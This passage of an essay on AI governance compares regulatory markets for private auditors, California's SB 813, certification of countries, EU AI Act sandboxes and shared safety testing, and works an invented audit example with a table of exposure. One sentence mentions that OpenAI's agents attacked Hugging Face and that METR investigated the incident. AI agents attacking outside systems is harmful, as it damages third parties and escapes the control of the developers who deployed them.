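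Better detection doesn't always help in this model, because it can deter companies from taking risks that would benefit society overall. A detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance. Bova and colleagues also found that when the risks were uncertain, private regulators balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did.

These results depend on the government being able to discover which unsafe companies the private regulators missed, because otherwise it can't tell when to take its money back. But a government that can do this has less need for private regulators. Spot checks might be a workable compromise, since a government needs fewer experts to recheck one model in ten than to check them all. The simulations also have 50 companies and 50 regulators imitating whoever does best, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

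### What California enacted

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates state-approved private auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them, so it enacts only part of Hadfield and Clark's idea.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, much as private regulators would in a regulatory market. The agency must also write procedures for ending a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest. Each organisation must report its methods to the agency and legislature every year, which could help other states learn from them.

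However, the act sets no safety outcome for these organisations to achieve. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that passes an audit can mention it in court, but the audit doesn't settle whether the developer is to blame for a harm.

Earlier drafts came closer to a regulatory market. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* says that under the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private regulators for three-year renewable terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says certification might also have protected developers from liability. That would have given developers a reason to hire a private regulator, and an even stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

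The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June 2026 version of the bill, under which a commission would have published a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The commission would have reviewed both at least once a year. Legislators dropped the commission and both standards, and the final act requires the agency only to review its criteria "regularly".

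Demand for these auditors may have to come from outside California. Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers, and a California designation might help an auditor find work there. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

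Staying independent may be expensive for auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The model came from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the fees don't depend on the result. It requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement, but it doesn't mention free computing.

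### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023) that an international body should certify countries instead of companies or models. The body would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforced them. Certified countries would limit trade with those that failed, for example by refusing their AI products or withholding advanced chips.

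Trade limits on uncertified countries are the most direct answer to arbitrage, because they penalize a government for adopting a weak rule. In the earlier two-country game, they would remove the temptation to be lax if the lax country lost more from them than the 2 it gained. Careful developers in an uncertified country would suffer too, which would give them a reason to press their government for stronger rules.

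Certified countries could still meet the standard in different ways and learn from each other. But a mistake in the standard would affect every country that wanted to keep trading, much as the Basel rules' treatment of mortgages affected banks in many countries.

The certifying body would also have to judge whether a government enforces its rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, shows what this might involve. For AI agents, it puts a country in the top tier if it has rules covering their permissions, human oversight and traceability, and has taken regulatory action. A country can meet most of these criteria by writing rules, without enforcing them. Other countries may fail to enforce their rules because they can't afford inspectors, and trade limits would do little to help them.

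The largest obstacle is that the most important countries would be the hardest to penalise. If other countries refused American AI products, for example, they would lose access to many of the best models.

### Testing under a regulator's supervision

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one for financial technology in 2016, modelled on clinical trials for medicines.

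The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, where a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with a national authority, which advises it on the law. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national authorities may interpret the act differently, which could encourage "sandbox arbitrage". For example, a company with a doubtful hiring tool could apply to the country with the most relaxed view of what counts as accurate, then use that country's advice to defend the tool across the EU.

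Completing a sandbox doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the act, so authorities elsewhere can still challenge it. That limits the damage from arbitrage, but Ahern thinks it could discourage companies from taking part. She bases her warning on legal analysis and countries' preparations up to June 2025, not on observed cases. She recommends common guidance from the European Commission but leaves the sandboxes to national authorities.

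Sandboxes under the AI Act can't relax its requirements, so they are mainly a way to learn how to comply with an existing rule. To find out whether a different rule would work better, a regulator would have to suspend the existing one for some participants, as a few financial sandboxes have done. Suspending rules this way would also give companies more reason to choose the most permissive country.

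By 2024, about 70% of EU countries had sandboxes for financial technology, but Ahern found little research on how well sandboxes work. Some studies link them to more investment in the industry, and findings on competition are mixed, but none of this shows that sandboxes make products safer. Sandboxes also take a lot of staff time to help a few companies.

Sandboxes suit products that can do only limited harm during a small trial, such as a hiring tool that a few employers use. They are much less suitable for a frontier model that might cause serious harm during testing.

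### Sharing tests without sharing laws

Governments can also develop safety tests together while keeping separate laws. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

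Thurnherr notes that members agreed to share research, test results and technical tools only "as appropriate". She suggests that they work towards agreement on how likely a danger is and how to estimate it, while each country decides how much risk to accept.

This arrangement helps countries learn without locking them into a rule. Thurnherr also hopes that agreement on good standards would leave developers fewer places with weak rules to move to, but the network doesn't oblige countries to use what they learn. The institutes could also all make the same mistake, so she thinks several of them should check important results, even if that duplicates work.

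A developer that loses trust in an institute can also stop sharing information unless the law compels it to cooperate. The network might therefore learn more if its members had stronger domestic laws.

### One audit under three designs

An invented example shows how differently these designs can perform. Five countries, including Arden and Brill, require an independent audit of every frontier model that includes a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Someone develops a new test. In one case, the old test has stopped working and the new one is better. In the other, the old test still works and the new one misses dangerous models, although its inventors believe it is an improvement.

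Under a *floor*, Brill adds the new test after three months and keeps the old one. The other four countries copy Brill a year later. If the new test is better, Brill is exposed to dangerous models for three months and the others for 15 months each, a total of 63 country-months. If the new test is worse, no country is exposed, because the old test still applies everywhere.

Under a *departure procedure*, Brill asks to replace the old test, and the review takes nine months. The other four adopt the replacement a year after Brill does. If the new test is better, Brill is exposed for 9 months and the others for 21 months each, a total of 93 months. If it is worse and the panel wrongly approves it, monitoring reveals the mistake after a year, before the others have adopted it, so only Brill is exposed, for 12 months.

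Under a *regulatory market*, a private auditor licensed in all five countries starts using the new test immediately, while its competitors keep the old one. Suppose every developer hires whichever auditor is easier to pass. Once a year, the governments plant flaws in some models and revoke the licence of any auditor that misses them. Dangerous models get through in all five countries until this check, which is six months away on average. The total is therefore 30 country-months, whether the faulty test is the new one or the old one.

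| Design | Exposure if the new test is better | Exposure if the new test is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 63 country-months | 0 |
| Departure procedure | 93 country-months | 12 country-months |
| Regulatory market with yearly checks | 30 country-months | 30 country-months |

If the five could instead amend the common rule only together, and each had a 90% chance of agreeing in any year, they would take about 20 months on average to adopt the better test, or about 100 country-months in total.

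The regulatory market corrects the outdated test fastest, but only because the governments check the auditors every year. With a check every four years, its total would rise to 120 country-months in either case. Without checks, the faulty test could remain in use until an accident exposed it. A floor spreads a better test more slowly but can't make anyone less safe than before, which matters most when one failure could be catastrophic.

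The departure procedure does worse than the floor in both cases here, because Brill needs permission and then gives up the old test. It does better when two rules can't sensibly apply together, or when keeping both is too expensive. The reviewers could also let Brill use the new test immediately if Brill kept the old one for a trial period. Developers in Brill would pay for both tests, but a mistake in the new one wouldn't leave Brill unprotected during the trial.
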